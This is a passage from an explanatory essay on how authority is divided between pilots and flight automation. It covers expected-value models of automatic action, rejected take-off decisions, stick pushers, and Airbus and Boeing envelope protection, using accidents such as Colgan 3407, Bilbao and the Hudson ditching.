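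Suppose a real hazard is present on 1,000 out of a million occasions. The automation catches 980 of the hazards and the pilot catches 950. The automation also acts 999 times when there is no hazard, compared with about 100 times for the pilot. The automation therefore catches 30 more hazards but takes about 899 more false actions. If missing a hazard does 1,000 units of harm, catching those 30 prevents 30,000 units. The automation is better only if each false action does less than about 33 units of harm, or about 3% of the harm of missing a hazard.

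### Adding the time budget

That pilot had unlimited time. In an emergency, a correct judgment only counts as a hit if it comes within the time budget, so the designer should use:

pilot's timed hit rate = untimed hit rate × chance of responding in time

If half of pilots respond in time, the timed hit rate is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The pilot now catches 475 of the 1,000 real hazards, which is 505 fewer than the automation. Automatic action is better as long as the stakes of a false action are below about 560. If 99% of pilots respond in time, the automation catches only about 40 more hazards than the pilot, and automatic action is better only if the stakes are below about 44.

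The next table uses the alert pilots from the ridge example, who have a median response time of 2 seconds.

| Time budget | Pilots who respond in time | Automatic action wins if the stakes of a false action are below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15% | 930 |
| 2 seconds | 50% | 560 |
| 3 seconds | 73% | 320 |
| 6 seconds | 95% | 86 |
| 10 seconds | 99% | 44 |

If a needless pull-up has stakes of 100 units because it sometimes injures people in the cabin, the automation should act first when the time budget is 3 seconds, and the pilot should decide when it is 6. If surprise doubles every pilot's response time, pilots need twice the time budget to reach the same row of the table, so the automation should still act first at 6 seconds.

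In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) multiply probabilities in a similar way for cars. A computer monitors whether the vehicle ahead brakes hard and whether the driver is already braking. The chance that a warning prevents a collision is the chance that the computer detects the danger, times the chance that it correctly determines that the driver is not braking, times the chance that the driver responds to the warning. If the computer brakes by itself, the last factor drops out, so automatic braking prevents at least as many collisions as a warning, even when the computer makes mistakes. But braking by mistake is worse than warning by mistake, because the car behind may hit the one that brakes.

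Multiplying the two chances assumes that slow pilots judge as accurately as fast ones. This probably overestimates the slow pilots' accuracy, since the confusion that delays a response can also make it wrong. The calculation above also leaves the pilot's false-action rate unchanged when time is short. If late approvals of false proposals also have no effect, that rate halves when half of the responses are late, and the limit drops from about 560 to about 530. The drop is small because the pilot makes so few false actions.

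### Engine failure during the take-off run

When an engine fails on the runway, whether the pilot or the automation should act can change within seconds. The answer depends on V1, the speed by which a pilot rejecting the take-off must have begun the first stopping action. Pilots call V1 the decision speed, but they must decide slightly before reaching it. Inagaki explains that V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway length, the conditions and whether the aircraft can safely lift off with one engine failed.

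Suppose V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. A pilot who takes 2 seconds to respond can begin stopping the aircraft by V1 only if the alert comes at 132 knots or below. A pilot who hesitates for another 3 seconds needs the alert by 120 knots. Automation that responds in a quarter of a second could still begin in time if the alert came at 139 knots.

In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) summarises his probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot may judge the alert correctly, judge it incorrectly, or hesitate because they cannot tell whether it is true. Hesitation is realistic because a blown tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. A hesitant pilot then assumes either that the engine has failed (the trustful policy) or that it is working (the distrustful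 policy).

In the model, a mistake leads to one of three losses. The aircraft may take off when it should have stopped, then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. It may stop for no reason. Or it may begin stopping after V1 and run off the end of the runway. Inagaki compared the expected losses of the automation, the trustful pilot and the distrustful pilot, given an engine-failure alert.

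| When the alert comes | Speed in the example | Who can start stopping by V1 | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Below 120 knots | The automation and any pilot | The pilot |
| Near V1 | 120 to 132 knots | The automation and a pilot who doesn't hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | 132 to 139 knots | Only the automation | Depends on the situation |
| Too close to V1 for anyone to stop in time | Above 139 knots | Nobody | The automation |

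Far below V1, a pilot's delay does little harm, and the pilot may recognise a false alert that the automation would presumably act on. Past V1, stopping would risk an overrun whether or not the alert is true, so the aircraft should continue. The automation needs only the speed to apply this rule, while a pilot who has just heard an alert may brake.

At 135 knots, only the automation can stop the aircraft in time. Automatic stopping is useful at that speed if most alerts are true and taking off with a failed engine is much worse than stopping needlessly. If the sensor often gives false alerts, the automation would repeatedly stop the aircraft at high speed when nothing is wrong. Inagaki concludes that authority over the decision should shift between the pilot and the automation with the situation, rather than always belonging to one of them.

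The distrustful pilot does at least as well as the trustful one in all four rows. This makes sense near V1, because the hesitation has used up the time for stopping and a pilot who then brakes is likely to overrun. It is less convincing at low speed, because an aircraft that continues on one engine from far below V1 may not reach flying speed before the runway ends. Inagaki's three losses don't include this accident.

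The model also covers only engine alerts. A pilot who pulls back to lift off and finds the controls jammed has a good reason to stop after V1, whatever the engine sensors show. Automation that forced the take-off to continue would need to recognise such cases or allow the pilot to override it.

### "Go" and "Abort" messages

Before handing the decision to the automation, a designer might try helping the pilot make it. The usual alert is "Engine failure", which the pilot must interpret as "stop" before V1 and "continue" afterwards. Inagaki notes that pilots sometimes make mistakes at this step. The system could instead display "Go" or "Abort", so that the automation interprets the failure but the pilot keeps authority over the action.

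In the model, when the alert comes too late for anyone to stop by V1, these messages make the expected losses equal for the automation and both kinds of pilot, so the automation loses its advantage. The case for automatic action at V1 therefore depends on whether real pilots follow the messages.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that advising "Go" or "Abort" worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. But such advice expires quickly. "Abort" may be right at 139 knots and dangerous two seconds later, when a slow pilot is about to act on it. They argue that this could affect people's trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and they proposed a display that shows how soon the advice will expire.

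The same three researchers also compared the two ways of dividing authority in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. In the manual mode, the human made every decision. In the other mode, the computer could take over and continue the take-off when it determined that a human could no longer begin to stop before V1. The researchers also varied the timing of the alert and the type of message. According to Inagaki, the "Go" and "Abort" messages helped people decide correctly, but some manual take-offs still ended in overruns, while none did when the computer could take over.

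This supports Inagaki's conclusion that better messages aren't enough, but his account doesn't give the number of participants or overruns, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was. The simulated computer also always had the correct speed and V1, which a real one might not. If the crew entered the wrong weight, for example, the calculated V1 would be wrong, and the computer would force the take-off to continue at the wrong time.

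Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Test of Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Indicates Successful Use* (1994) describes a research aircraft with a computer display that helps pilots monitor the take-off and decide whether to abort it. A display like this could improve the pilot's hit rate without risking a false activation, but the pilot would still need time to read it.

### Trust in automation that takes over

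Shifting authority helps only if pilots leave the system switched on. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) asked participants to rate their trust in automation that could take authority when time was short. Trust was higher when the automation was more reliable. It fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when participants wrongly disagreed with it.

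When participants could not interrupt the automation's safety actions, their trust held steady if the automation was 100% reliable. They tended to lower their trust ratings if it was highly but not entirely reliable. No real system is 100% reliable, so a designer who removes the pilot's power to intervene should expect some loss of trust, even if the calculation shows that intervention does more harm than good.

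A pilot who doesn't know why the automation acted can't tell a correct but unexpected action from a mistake. Itoh and colleagues conclude that the operator's awareness of the situation is important for making such automation acceptable. A display that showed the speed passing V1 as the computer took over might therefore keep a pilot from losing trust in the automation after it acted correctly.

### When the automation should trigger

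So far, the automation's hit rate and false-action rate have been fixed. In practice, the designer can change both by moving the threshold at which the automation acts. If the evidence can't improve any further, the expected-value rule is to act when:

chance that the hazard is real × stakes of the hazard > chance that it isn't × stakes of a false action

If missing a ridge is ten times as bad as pulling up needlessly, the automation should pull up when the chance of a ridge exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. At exactly that chance, 10 of every 11 pull-ups would be needless. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that engineers tend to accept more false alarms than missed detections, and this rule often justifies that choice.

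But the evidence usually improves as the hazard gets closer, so waiting reduces false actions, though it also leaves less time to recover. Suppose a pull-up always takes 4 seconds, and the software predicts the flight path more accurately near the ridge. Suppose also that detection is instant and the pilots respond as quickly as in the earlier table.

| Trigger, before impact | False triggers per 1,000 flights | Real ridges avoided without confirmation | Real ridges avoided if the pilot must confirm |
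|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 60 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 100% | 95% |
| 7 seconds | 5 | 100% | 73% |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 100% | 15% |

For 95% of pilots to confirm in time, the automation has to propose a pull-up 10 seconds before impact, which leads to 20 false proposals per 1,000 flights. If it acts without confirmation, it can wait until 5 seconds before impact and triggers falsely only once per 1,000 flights. Even if pilots reject 90% of the false proposals, they approve two needless pull-ups per 1,000 flights, and aircraft crash at 5% of the real ridges because the pilot doesn't confirm in time. In this example, automatic action causes fewer needless pull-ups and fewer crashes.

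Comparing the pilot and the automation at the same threshold would hide this advantage. The designer should set the best threshold for each arrangement before comparing the two. Frequent early warnings have another disadvantage, because a pilot who has rejected 19 false ones may be slower to believe the twentieth.

Sorkin and Woods showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* that the best alert threshold for automation working alone is not the best one when a person checks the alerts. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automation the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods modelled the person and the automation as observers of noisy, partly overlapping information, and found that overall performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring. An early threshold can work if the pilot checks every alert carefully,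 but if the pilot approves everything, each extra alert leads to a false action.

Waiting removes only the errors that better evidence would correct. A wrong terrain map or a sensor stuck at a false value will still be wrong 5 seconds before impact. Waiting also reduces the margin for a slow recovery. In the example, a trigger at 5 seconds leaves 1 second to spare, so an unusually heavy aircraft that needs 5.5 seconds to pull up would hit the ridge. A late trigger therefore suits hazards where the aircraft's response is predictable and the remaining errors come from uncertainty about the flight path.

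### Properties of an action that a designer can check

The criterion becomes easier to use when the designer turns each term into something to measure for a particular action.

| Property | What to check | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | The share of surprised crews who respond correctly before it runs out | The pilot's timed hit rate |
| Quality of sensing | How often the automation detects real hazards and reacts to false ones, and whether one fault can mislead all of its sensors | The automation's hit rate and false-action rate |
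| Harm if wrong | What the action does to an aircraft that is in no danger, in each phase of flight | The cost of a false action |
| Reversibility | How quickly the pilot can undo the action, and how much height, speed or runway it has used up by then | The cost of a false action |
| Override | How many pilots stop a false action in time, and how many stop a correct one | The cost of a false action and the automation's hit rate |

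The same action can do far more harm at one point in a flight than at another. Pushing the nose down for a few seconds at 35,000 feet may only alarm the passengers, but at 500 feet it can fly the aircraft into the ground. The designer should therefore check an action in every phase of flight where it can occur, and may want to give the automation authority in only some of them.

An action is easy to reverse only if the pilot can quickly undo its effects as well as the command. Retracting the speed brakes is easy to reverse, because a pilot who wanted them can extend them again within seconds and loses the extra drag only briefly. Pulling back the throttles at 135 knots during take-off is much harder to reverse. The pilot can push them forward again, but the aircraft has lost speed and used up runway, and it may be unable either to stop or to take off safely.

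An override reduces the stakes of a false action only if the pilot uses it in time. Suppose a false action has stakes of 20 if the pilot stops it early and 500 otherwise. If 90% of pilots stop it early, the average is 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 20 = 68. If only 40% do, the average is 308. A designer who assumes every pilot will stop it early would use 20 instead, and could give the automation far too much authority.

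Pilots may also override correct actions. If they cancel 2% of the automation's hits in the worked example, its hit rate drops from 0.98 to about 0.96. When 99% of pilots would have responded in time, this halves the stakes at which automatic action stops being worthwhile, from about 44 to about 22. When half would have responded in time, these stakes drop only from about 560 to about 540. Allowing overrides therefore does little harm when time is short, provided that pilots seldom cancel correct actions.

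People also seem to care about what the automation overrules. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did, perhaps because it stopped them from doing something they wanted to do. If pilots react the same way, the pilot's ability to override matters most for automation that opposes a deliberate command.

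When there is too little time even for a veto window, the automation can still announce the action as it begins. Inagaki and two colleagues added this arrangement to the ten-level scale as level 6.5. The pilot can't prevent the action but knows what the aircraft is doing, and so can more easily judge whether to override it.

### Objections to the calculation

The result depends heavily on the chance that the hazard is real, which is one of the hardest numbers to estimate. Few designers know the frequency of a rare emergency to within a factor of ten. If the hazard is real on 1 occasion in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the limits in the worked example drop from about 560 to 56 and from 44 to about 4.

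Designers may not need to know exactly how often the hazard is real. They can instead calculate the break-even point, the frequency above which automatic action is better, which is more honest than putting a single guess into the formula. Suppose that a false action has stakes of 20 and half of pilots respond in time. Automatic action is then better if the hazard is real on more than about one in 28,000 occasions, and a designer who is confident that it is doesn't need a more exact number. If 99% of pilots respond in time, the hazard has to be real on more than about one in 2,200 occasions, so there is more reason to doubt that automatic action is better.

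The false-action rate is easier to measure, because the designer can run the software on recorded flights without connecting it to the controls. If the software never triggers falsely on 3,000 independent occasions, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million occasions. There may be too few recorded flights to rule out a false action that could crash the aircraft, so the designer also has to test what the software does when its sensors fail.

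The criterion requires only a judgment of how bad a false action is relative to a missed hazard, not a separate value for each. This is also a reply to the objection that a crash and a needless pull-up don't belong on one scale. When half of pilots respond in time, the designer has to judge whether a false action is more than 56% as bad as a missed hazard. A brief, needless climb clearly isn't that bad. If a false action would nearly always destroy the aircraft, it clearly exceeds the limit, and the pilot should keep authority even though half of pilots would respond too late. Cases near the limit are harder because reasonable people may disagree about the ratio.

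Using a ratio leaves some moral questions open. A false action can kill people who were in no danger, and some would consider this worse than failing to save people who were in danger. A designer who agrees can give false actions more weight, but should say so. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One well-known alternative is to choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad, but this doesn't help when the worst outcome of both is a crash.

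A more serious problem is that the pilot's hit rate may change after the automation is installed. Inagaki reports an experiment in which 20 students drove with a cruise control that could brake only gently, so they had to brake themselves when the vehicle ahead braked hard. They had no alert to do so in the first three trials, then a correct one in each of the next seven. In the eleventh trial the alert failed, and they were significantly late to respond because they had learned to wait for it.

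The problem is unlikely to be limited to students in a car simulator, though they are a poor substitute for trained pilots. Pritchett argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that people are poor monitors and that most autonomous systems can't detect their own limits and signal for help. This combination is especially dangerous when the automation misses a hazard, because the pilot gets no warning and may have stopped looking.

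The calculation should use the hit rate of pilots who have used the automation long enough to rely on it, because the hit rate of a pilot who has never had it would overstate how much help the pilot provides as a backup. In the worked example, the automation misses 20 of every 1,000 real hazards. If pilots still watch for the hazard and catch half of those 20, the combined hit rate is 0.99. If they rely on the automation entirely, it stays at 0.98. *Designing automation for human use* (Parasuraman, 2000) likewise treats the effects on human performance as the primary test of which functions to automate and how far.

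Reliance on automation can also strengthen the case for automatic action. Inagaki and a colleague simulated drivers whose attention declined while the cruise control worked well. They compared an alert alone, an alert followed by automatic braking if the driver didn't respond, and an alert with immediate automatic braking. The alert alone led to significantly more accidents than either of the other two. If automation has made people slower to respond, a designer shouldn't rely on their response in an emergency. The designer could instead reduce the automation in normal operation to keep people attentive, but this would give them more routine work.

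Jamieson and Skraaning would probably still be sceptical, because they doubt that human-factors models predict performance well. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, they prefer to build prototypes and test them. Their objection is strong when a designer fills in the formula without testing and treats the answer as a prediction. It is weaker if the designer uses the formula to find out which number matters most, such as the share of surprised crews who respond within 3 seconds, and then measures that number in a simulator.

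## Flight envelope protection: limits on what a pilot can command

In the ridge example, the automation pulls up because the pilot has not, whereas envelope protection usually limits or resists something the pilot has commanded. A pilot can't exceed a hard limit by moving the controls, but can exceed a soft limit with extra force or a deliberate action. Airbus mostly chose hard limits for its fly-by-wire airliners and Boeing chose soft ones. Pilots and engineers have argued over which is safer since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988.

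### Stick pushers

The stick pusher is an older and simpler form of envelope protection. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack. As the angle approaches the stall, a stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn the pilot. If the angle keeps rising, the pusher drives the column forward, which lowers the nose.

Designers fit pushers mainly to aircraft that would behave dangerously in a stall. On some aircraft with the tailplane on top of the fin, the disturbed air behind a stalled wing can cover the tailplane, and the pilot may then be unable to lower the nose. A pusher is still a soft limit, and FlightGlobal notes that designers let pilots overpower it. This is sensible because a faulty vane could make the pusher force a healthy aircraft towards the ground.

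Two crews used this freedom to override a pusher that had activated correctly. In June 1972, a British European Airways Trident took off from London Heathrow, and its crew retracted the droops when the aircraft was flying about 60 knots too slow. Droops are hinged sections at the front of the wing that let it fly slowly. Without them, the aircraft began to stall, and the shaker and pusher operated. The crew then switched off the stall recovery system. The Trident hit a field near Staines about two and a half minutes into the flight, and all 118 people aboard died, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. A photograph of the wreckage listed by The National Archives shows the pusher's lever in the "inhibited" position.

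Hansard (1973), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists the immediate causes that the public inquiry found. They include the crew's failure to work out why the pusher had operated and their use of the override lever. The inquiry found no fault with the Trident itself. Safe use of an override depends on the crew's judgment, and the underlying causes included the captain's abnormal heart condition, which had impaired his.

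The second crew were flying Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, towards Buffalo, New York, on a February night in 2009. They did not notice their speed dropping, and the stick shaker activated at 131 knots. The NTSB found that the aircraft was not yet close to stalling. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions that triggered the warning at a speed 15 knots higher, which gave them a margin of 20 to 22 knots instead of the usual 5 to 7. The captain only had to lower the nose and add full power. Instead, he pulled back with a force of 37 pounds and added some power, and the wing stalled.

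The pusher activated three times in the next 20 seconds or so. The captain pulled back after each activation, with 41 pounds of force, then 90, then 160. It took 80 pounds to override the pusher initially and 66 pounds to keep holding against it. The aircraft crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

The NTSB concluded that the captain's inputs were consistent with startle and confusion, and that he did not recognise the stick pusher's action as a proper step in a stall recovery. If he had let the pusher lower the nose and then responded correctly, the aircraft might have regained flying speed in time, though this was uncertain because the first officer had raised the flaps, which increased the stall speed.

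Requiring a high force to override the stick pusher stops light or accidental pulls, but it does not reliably stop mistaken ones. The captain of Colgan flight 3407 pulled with twice the force needed. A frightened pilot can apparently pull as hard as one who has a good reason to override the pusher. Raising the threshold to 200 pounds might have saved flight 3407, but it would also leave many pilots unable to override the pusher when it activates wrongly.

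Training is another possible remedy. The captain may have seen a pusher demonstrated in a simulator for his previous aircraft, but the investigators could not establish whether he had seen one on the Q400. The NTSB wanted stall training to include full stalls and a demonstration of the pusher. Such training would help a pilot recognise the push, though it couldn't reproduce the surprise of a real one.

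### Airbus normal law

The A320 has hard limits instead of a pusher. Its pilots command the flight-control computers with a sidestick, a small lever beside the seat. A control law determines how the aircraft responds to the stick's movements. Normal law applies when the system is working properly.

Moving the sidestick forwards or backwards in normal flight commands a load factor, which is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight. In level flight it is 1, written 1 g. Pulling back might command 1.3 g, which curves the flight path upwards. If the pilot centres the stick, the computers return to about 1 g and hold the new path, trimming the aircraft automatically. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll, and centring it holds the bank angle.

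The computers then limit what these commands can do. The usual limits are:

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and slats retracted | −1 g to +2.5 g |
| Load factor, flaps or slats extended | 0 g to +2 g |
| Bank angle | 67°, and back to 33° if the pilot releases the stick |
| Pitch attitude | 30° nose-up (25° at low speed) and 15° nose-down |
| Speed | 350 knots or 82% of the speed of sound, above which the computers raise the nose |
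| Angle of attack | A maximum slightly below the stall |

The bank limit of 67° matches the load-factor limit of 2.5 g. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 ÷ cos(bank angle), so a 67° bank takes about 2.5 g, and a steeper level turn would exceed the load-factor limit. The speed limit differs slightly from the others because the aircraft can go a little above it before the nose comes up.

As the aircraft slows, the angle-of-attack protections come in one after another:

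1. **Angle-of-attack protection.** Above a threshold, the sidestick stops commanding load factor and commands angle of attack directly. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to the threshold angle and stays there.
2. **Automatic full thrust.** At a higher angle, the engines go to full thrust wherever the pilot has set the thrust levers. Airbus calls this function alpha floor. It does not operate in the last 100 feet before landing.
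3. **Maximum angle.** Holding the stick fully back takes the aircraft to this angle but no further.

In normal law, the pilot can't stall the aircraft by pulling back, but can still run out of speed and height. At the maximum angle of attack, an aircraft without enough thrust keeps sinking, and pulling harder won't make it climb.

### When the limits disappear

Computers can enforce these limits only if they have data on the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle of attack. When enough sensors or computers fail, the aircraft changes to alternate law. This normally keeps the load-factor limit but drops the pitch limit and often the bank limit, though the details depend on the aircraft and the fault. It can also drop the hard angle-of-attack limit and the automatic full thrust. The A320 replaces them with a stall warning and a gentle nose-down tendency that the pilot can override.

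In direct law, the sidestick sets the position of the control surfaces much as a conventional column would. All the limits are gone, and the pilot has to trim by hand.

Pulling fully back on the stick is therefore safe in normal law but can stall the aircraft in alternate or direct law. A display shows which law is active, but the crew may miss it in an emergency, and the fault that changed the law often also confuses them. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The crew pulled it into a stall that they never recognised, and everyone aboard died.

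The loss of envelope protection after a fault weakens the case for hard limits, because a pilot who has spent years relying on the aircraft to prevent stalls may be less ready to avoid one without that help. A designer could reply that the same faults would confuse a crew in any aircraft. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners also lose their envelope protection when they change to a less capable control mode, but their pilots have always had to avoid stalls themselves.

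### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, has a conventional column and wheel. Computer-controlled actuators make these harder to move near a limit. As the aircraft slows towards the stall, the pilot has to pull harder on the column to keep the nose up, and the stick shaker comes on. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft. The autothrottle can also engage by itself at low speed if the crew has left it armed.

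The wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank when the aircraft banks past about 35°. The pilot can hold the wheel against this force and bank further, but the aircraft rolls back if the pilot lets go. The column similarly resists a push that would take the aircraft above its maximum speed. Boeing did not add a hard limit on load factor.

With Boeing's control column, the pilot can feel that a limit is near without looking at an instrument. The A320's sidestick gives no such cue. Boeing's two columns also move together, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing, while the A320's sidesticks move independently.

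### One pull-up in both designs

Suppose a pilot in each type is flying at 250 knots in cloud when a terrain warning sounds, and each aircraft stalls at 150 knots in level flight. The most lift a wing can produce increases with the square of the speed, so the highest load factor available is (250 ÷ 150)², or about 2.8 g.

When an Airbus pilot selects full thrust and holds the sidestick all the way back, the load factor rises to 2.5 g and stops. If the climb slows the aircraft below about 237 knots, the wing can no longer produce 2.5 g, and the angle-of-attack limit takes over. At 200 knots, this limit allows about 1.8 g. If the speed brakes are out, they retract automatically, as Inagaki wanted them to at Cali.

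The Boeing pilot also selects full thrust, but has to retract the speed brakes by hand. The pilot then raises the nose to about 20° and, if the terrain is still a threat, keeps pulling until the stick shaker starts. The pilot then has to stay at the edge of the warning, easing off if the shaking gets too strong and pulling again if it stops.

How much height the aircraft gains depends on how hard the pilot pulls. Compared with its original path, the gain in the first few seconds is roughly:

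height gained = ½ × (load factor − 1) × 9.8 m/s² × time²

This ignores the time the load factor takes to build up and the speed lost in the climb. After 4 seconds it gives:

| Load factor | Height gained in 4 seconds |
|---|---|
| 1.5 g | 39 metres |
| 2 g | 78 metres |
| 2.5 g | 118 metres |
| 2.8 g | 141 metres |

The Boeing pilot can also pull 2.5 g, but has probably never felt it in an airliner and usually has no instrument that shows it. A cautious pilot who stops at 1.5 g gains only a third of the height the Airbus pilot does. A pilot who pulls as hard as the wing allows gains 23 metres more than the Airbus pilot, but exceeds the maximum load the aircraft was designed to meet in service. The aircraft probably wouldn't break, because airliner structures must withstand 1.5 times that maximum.

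### The case for each kind of limit

When the A320 was new, Airbus argued that the aircraft's limits free the pilot from uncertainty. A pilot who can't overstress or stall the aircraft has no reason to pull gently at first. In the example, pulling hard immediately makes a difference of up to 79 metres in 4 seconds. This matters most when the time budget is too short for the pilot to find the limit gradually.

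Pilots can also exceed a limit without knowing it. In November 2001, the copilot of an American Airlines A300, an older Airbus without fly-by-wire controls, moved the rudder hard from side to side after take-off from New York. The loads broke off the fin and the aircraft crashed. A limit on rudder commands might have prevented this, whereas the copilot would have had only a few seconds to respond to a warning.

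Supporters of soft limits reply that a designer can't foresee every emergency. In 1994, an attacker armed with hammers tried to take over a FedEx DC-10, and the crew manoeuvred violently to keep him off his feet. They survived and landed. A designer probably wouldn't have anticipated this reason to bank steeply, and a hard limit would have restricted how violently the crew could manoeuvre.

The usual example in the debate over hard limits is the China Airlines 747 that dived near California in 1985. The pilot pulled out at about 5 g, twice the design load, which damaged the tail but saved the aircraft. With a hard limit of 2.5 g, he might or might not have had enough height to recover, because pulling out at 2.5 g takes about 2.7 times as much height as at 5 g at the same speed. Airbus answered that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have held it level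 when the engine failed. This is a good answer for that accident, but a mid-air collision or a violent gust could put any aircraft in a dive.

The two sides disagree partly about how often a pilot who exceeds a limit is right to do so. Suppose pilots try to exceed a limit in 1,000 emergencies, and only 10 have a good reason. A hard limit stops all 990 mistakes, but also the 10 justified attempts. Suppose a soft limit stops 80% of the mistakes, and 9 of the 10 pilots with a good reason override it. The soft limit then allows 198 mistakes and 9 justified attempts, so it is better only if blocking a justified attempt does more than 22 times as much harm as allowing a mistake.

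If 100 of the 1,000 attempts were justified, the soft limit would allow 180 mistakes and help 90 pilots, so it would break even if blocking a justified attempt were only twice as harmful as allowing a mistaken one. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But judging by Colgan, a soft limit may stop fewer than 80% of mistaken attempts by startled pilots, and stalls from mistaken pulls seem far more common than emergencies like the DC-10's. Hard limits therefore look better for stalls, if they are set in the right place.

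### The Bilbao landing

In February 2001, an A320's angle-of-attack protection stopped two pilots from taking a correct action as their Iberia flight from Barcelona was landing at Bilbao at night, in gusts of up to 25 knots. The pilot flying had 423 hours of total flight time and was under the captain's supervision. They had disconnected the autopilot at 400 feet.

According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft met an updraft at about 200 feet, and the crew lowered the nose to counter it. The aircraft then met a downdraft and lost airspeed at 50 feet. Both pilots pulled back to flare, or raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent, but the nose did not come up. The captain selected full thrust to abandon the landing, but the aircraft hit the runway at about 1,200 feet per minute with its nose slightly down.

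The impact reached 4.75 g, collapsed the nose gear and damaged the structure too badly to be worth repairing. Twenty-five people were injured in the evacuation, one seriously. *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), by Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, names the activation of the angle-of-attack protection as the cause. The protection activated under a combination of vertical gusts, windshear and inputs from both pilots that the designers had not accounted for.

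Vertical gusts change the angle of attack even if the pilot does nothing. At the aircraft's planned approach speed of 142 knots (73 metres per second), an updraft of 5 metres per second raises the angle of attack by about 4°. A protection system that reacts to such a brief rise could respond as though the pilot had nearly stalled the aircraft.

The independent sidesticks made the problem worse. The computers add the two pilots' inputs together, and a "dual input" announcement sounds when both are moving their sticks. Either pilot can press a button to cancel the other's input, but this doesn't remove the angle-of-attack limit. At 50 feet the crew also had no time to switch off computers, so they had no practical way to override the limit.

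A pilot in a 777 could have pulled through the added force. A soft limit still might not have saved the aircraft, since a hard pull in a downdraft near the stall can end in an equally heavy landing. But Bilbao is strong evidence for the main argument against hard limits, because the designers had missed a combination of events. The investigators did not blame a broken sensor, and the pilots responded sensibly.

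Airbus kept the hard limit and changed the software. FlightGlobal reported that the protection had been oversensitive to sudden changes in angle of attack combined with rapid stick movements, and that Airbus had already modified it once before. According to *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001*, a summary of the investigation, regulators certified the new software by mid-2001, and airlines had updated the whole fleet by the end of 2002. A mistake in a hard limit affects every aircraft that uses the software, but the manufacturer can correct it in all of them, which is much harder to do with pilots' habits.

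### The Hudson ditching

The US Airways airliner that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 was also an A320. Geese had damaged both its engines at about 2,800 feet over New York. A double engine failure can put an Airbus into alternate law, but this aircraft still had enough electrical power to stay in normal law, so its protections worked throughout the descent.

The aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below its lowest selectable speed for the last 200 feet of the descent, though the captain thought his speed was safe. The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet. He pulled the stick back progressively below 100 feet and had it fully back in the last 50. The NTSB found that the protections reduced the effect of this pull. The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, about 3.5° below the 17.5° maximum for its weight and flap setting.

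The reduction came from a feature of the protection software that damps slow pitching oscillations, according to a passage from the NTSB's performance study quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on a pilots' forum. In these oscillations, called phugoids, an aircraft left to itself can slowly trade height for speed and back again. The damping is useful in ordinary flight, but a pilot flaring over water wants the nose to come up immediately.

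The FAA and NTSB accounts differ in emphasis. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes the protection as inhibiting the flare. The NTSB agrees that it reduced the captain's inputs, but adds that the aircraft still gave the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at the time. The NTSB also says the protections let him pull fully back without risking a stall.

Nobody knows how much softer the landing would have been with the extra 3.5°. According to the forum post, the aircraft was descending at 750 feet per minute at touchdown. If the extra angle had added lift equal to a tenth of the aircraft's weight for one second, it would have reduced the descent rate by about 190 feet per minute, or a quarter. But a larger angle also adds drag, and a slight misjudgment would have stalled the aircraft just above the water.

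The low speed seems to have mattered more than the protection. The NTSB concluded that the low speed contributed to the difficulty of the flare, the high descent rate and the damage to the fuselage. In simulator tests after the accident, pilots who knew the engines would fail met Airbus's target conditions for touchdown only once in 12 attempts. A system that helped the captain keep his speed up might therefore have been more useful than a softer limit.

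The captain also had poor cues about his speed. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground proximity alerts take priority over it, and 15 of those sounded below 300 feet. He could have seen the speed on his display, but his attention was on the flight path. He would have felt the low speed through a control column that became heavier. This advantage of Boeing's design doesn't depend on letting the pilot exceed the limit, and a manufacturer could combine it with a hard limit by adding force to a sidestick.

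Airbus's training did not explain that the protection could reduce a pilot's inputs before the aircraft reached its maximum angle of attack. The NTSB recommended adding this to the training. Without it, a pilot who expects full back stick to give the maximum angle could rely on a flare that the aircraft won't perform.

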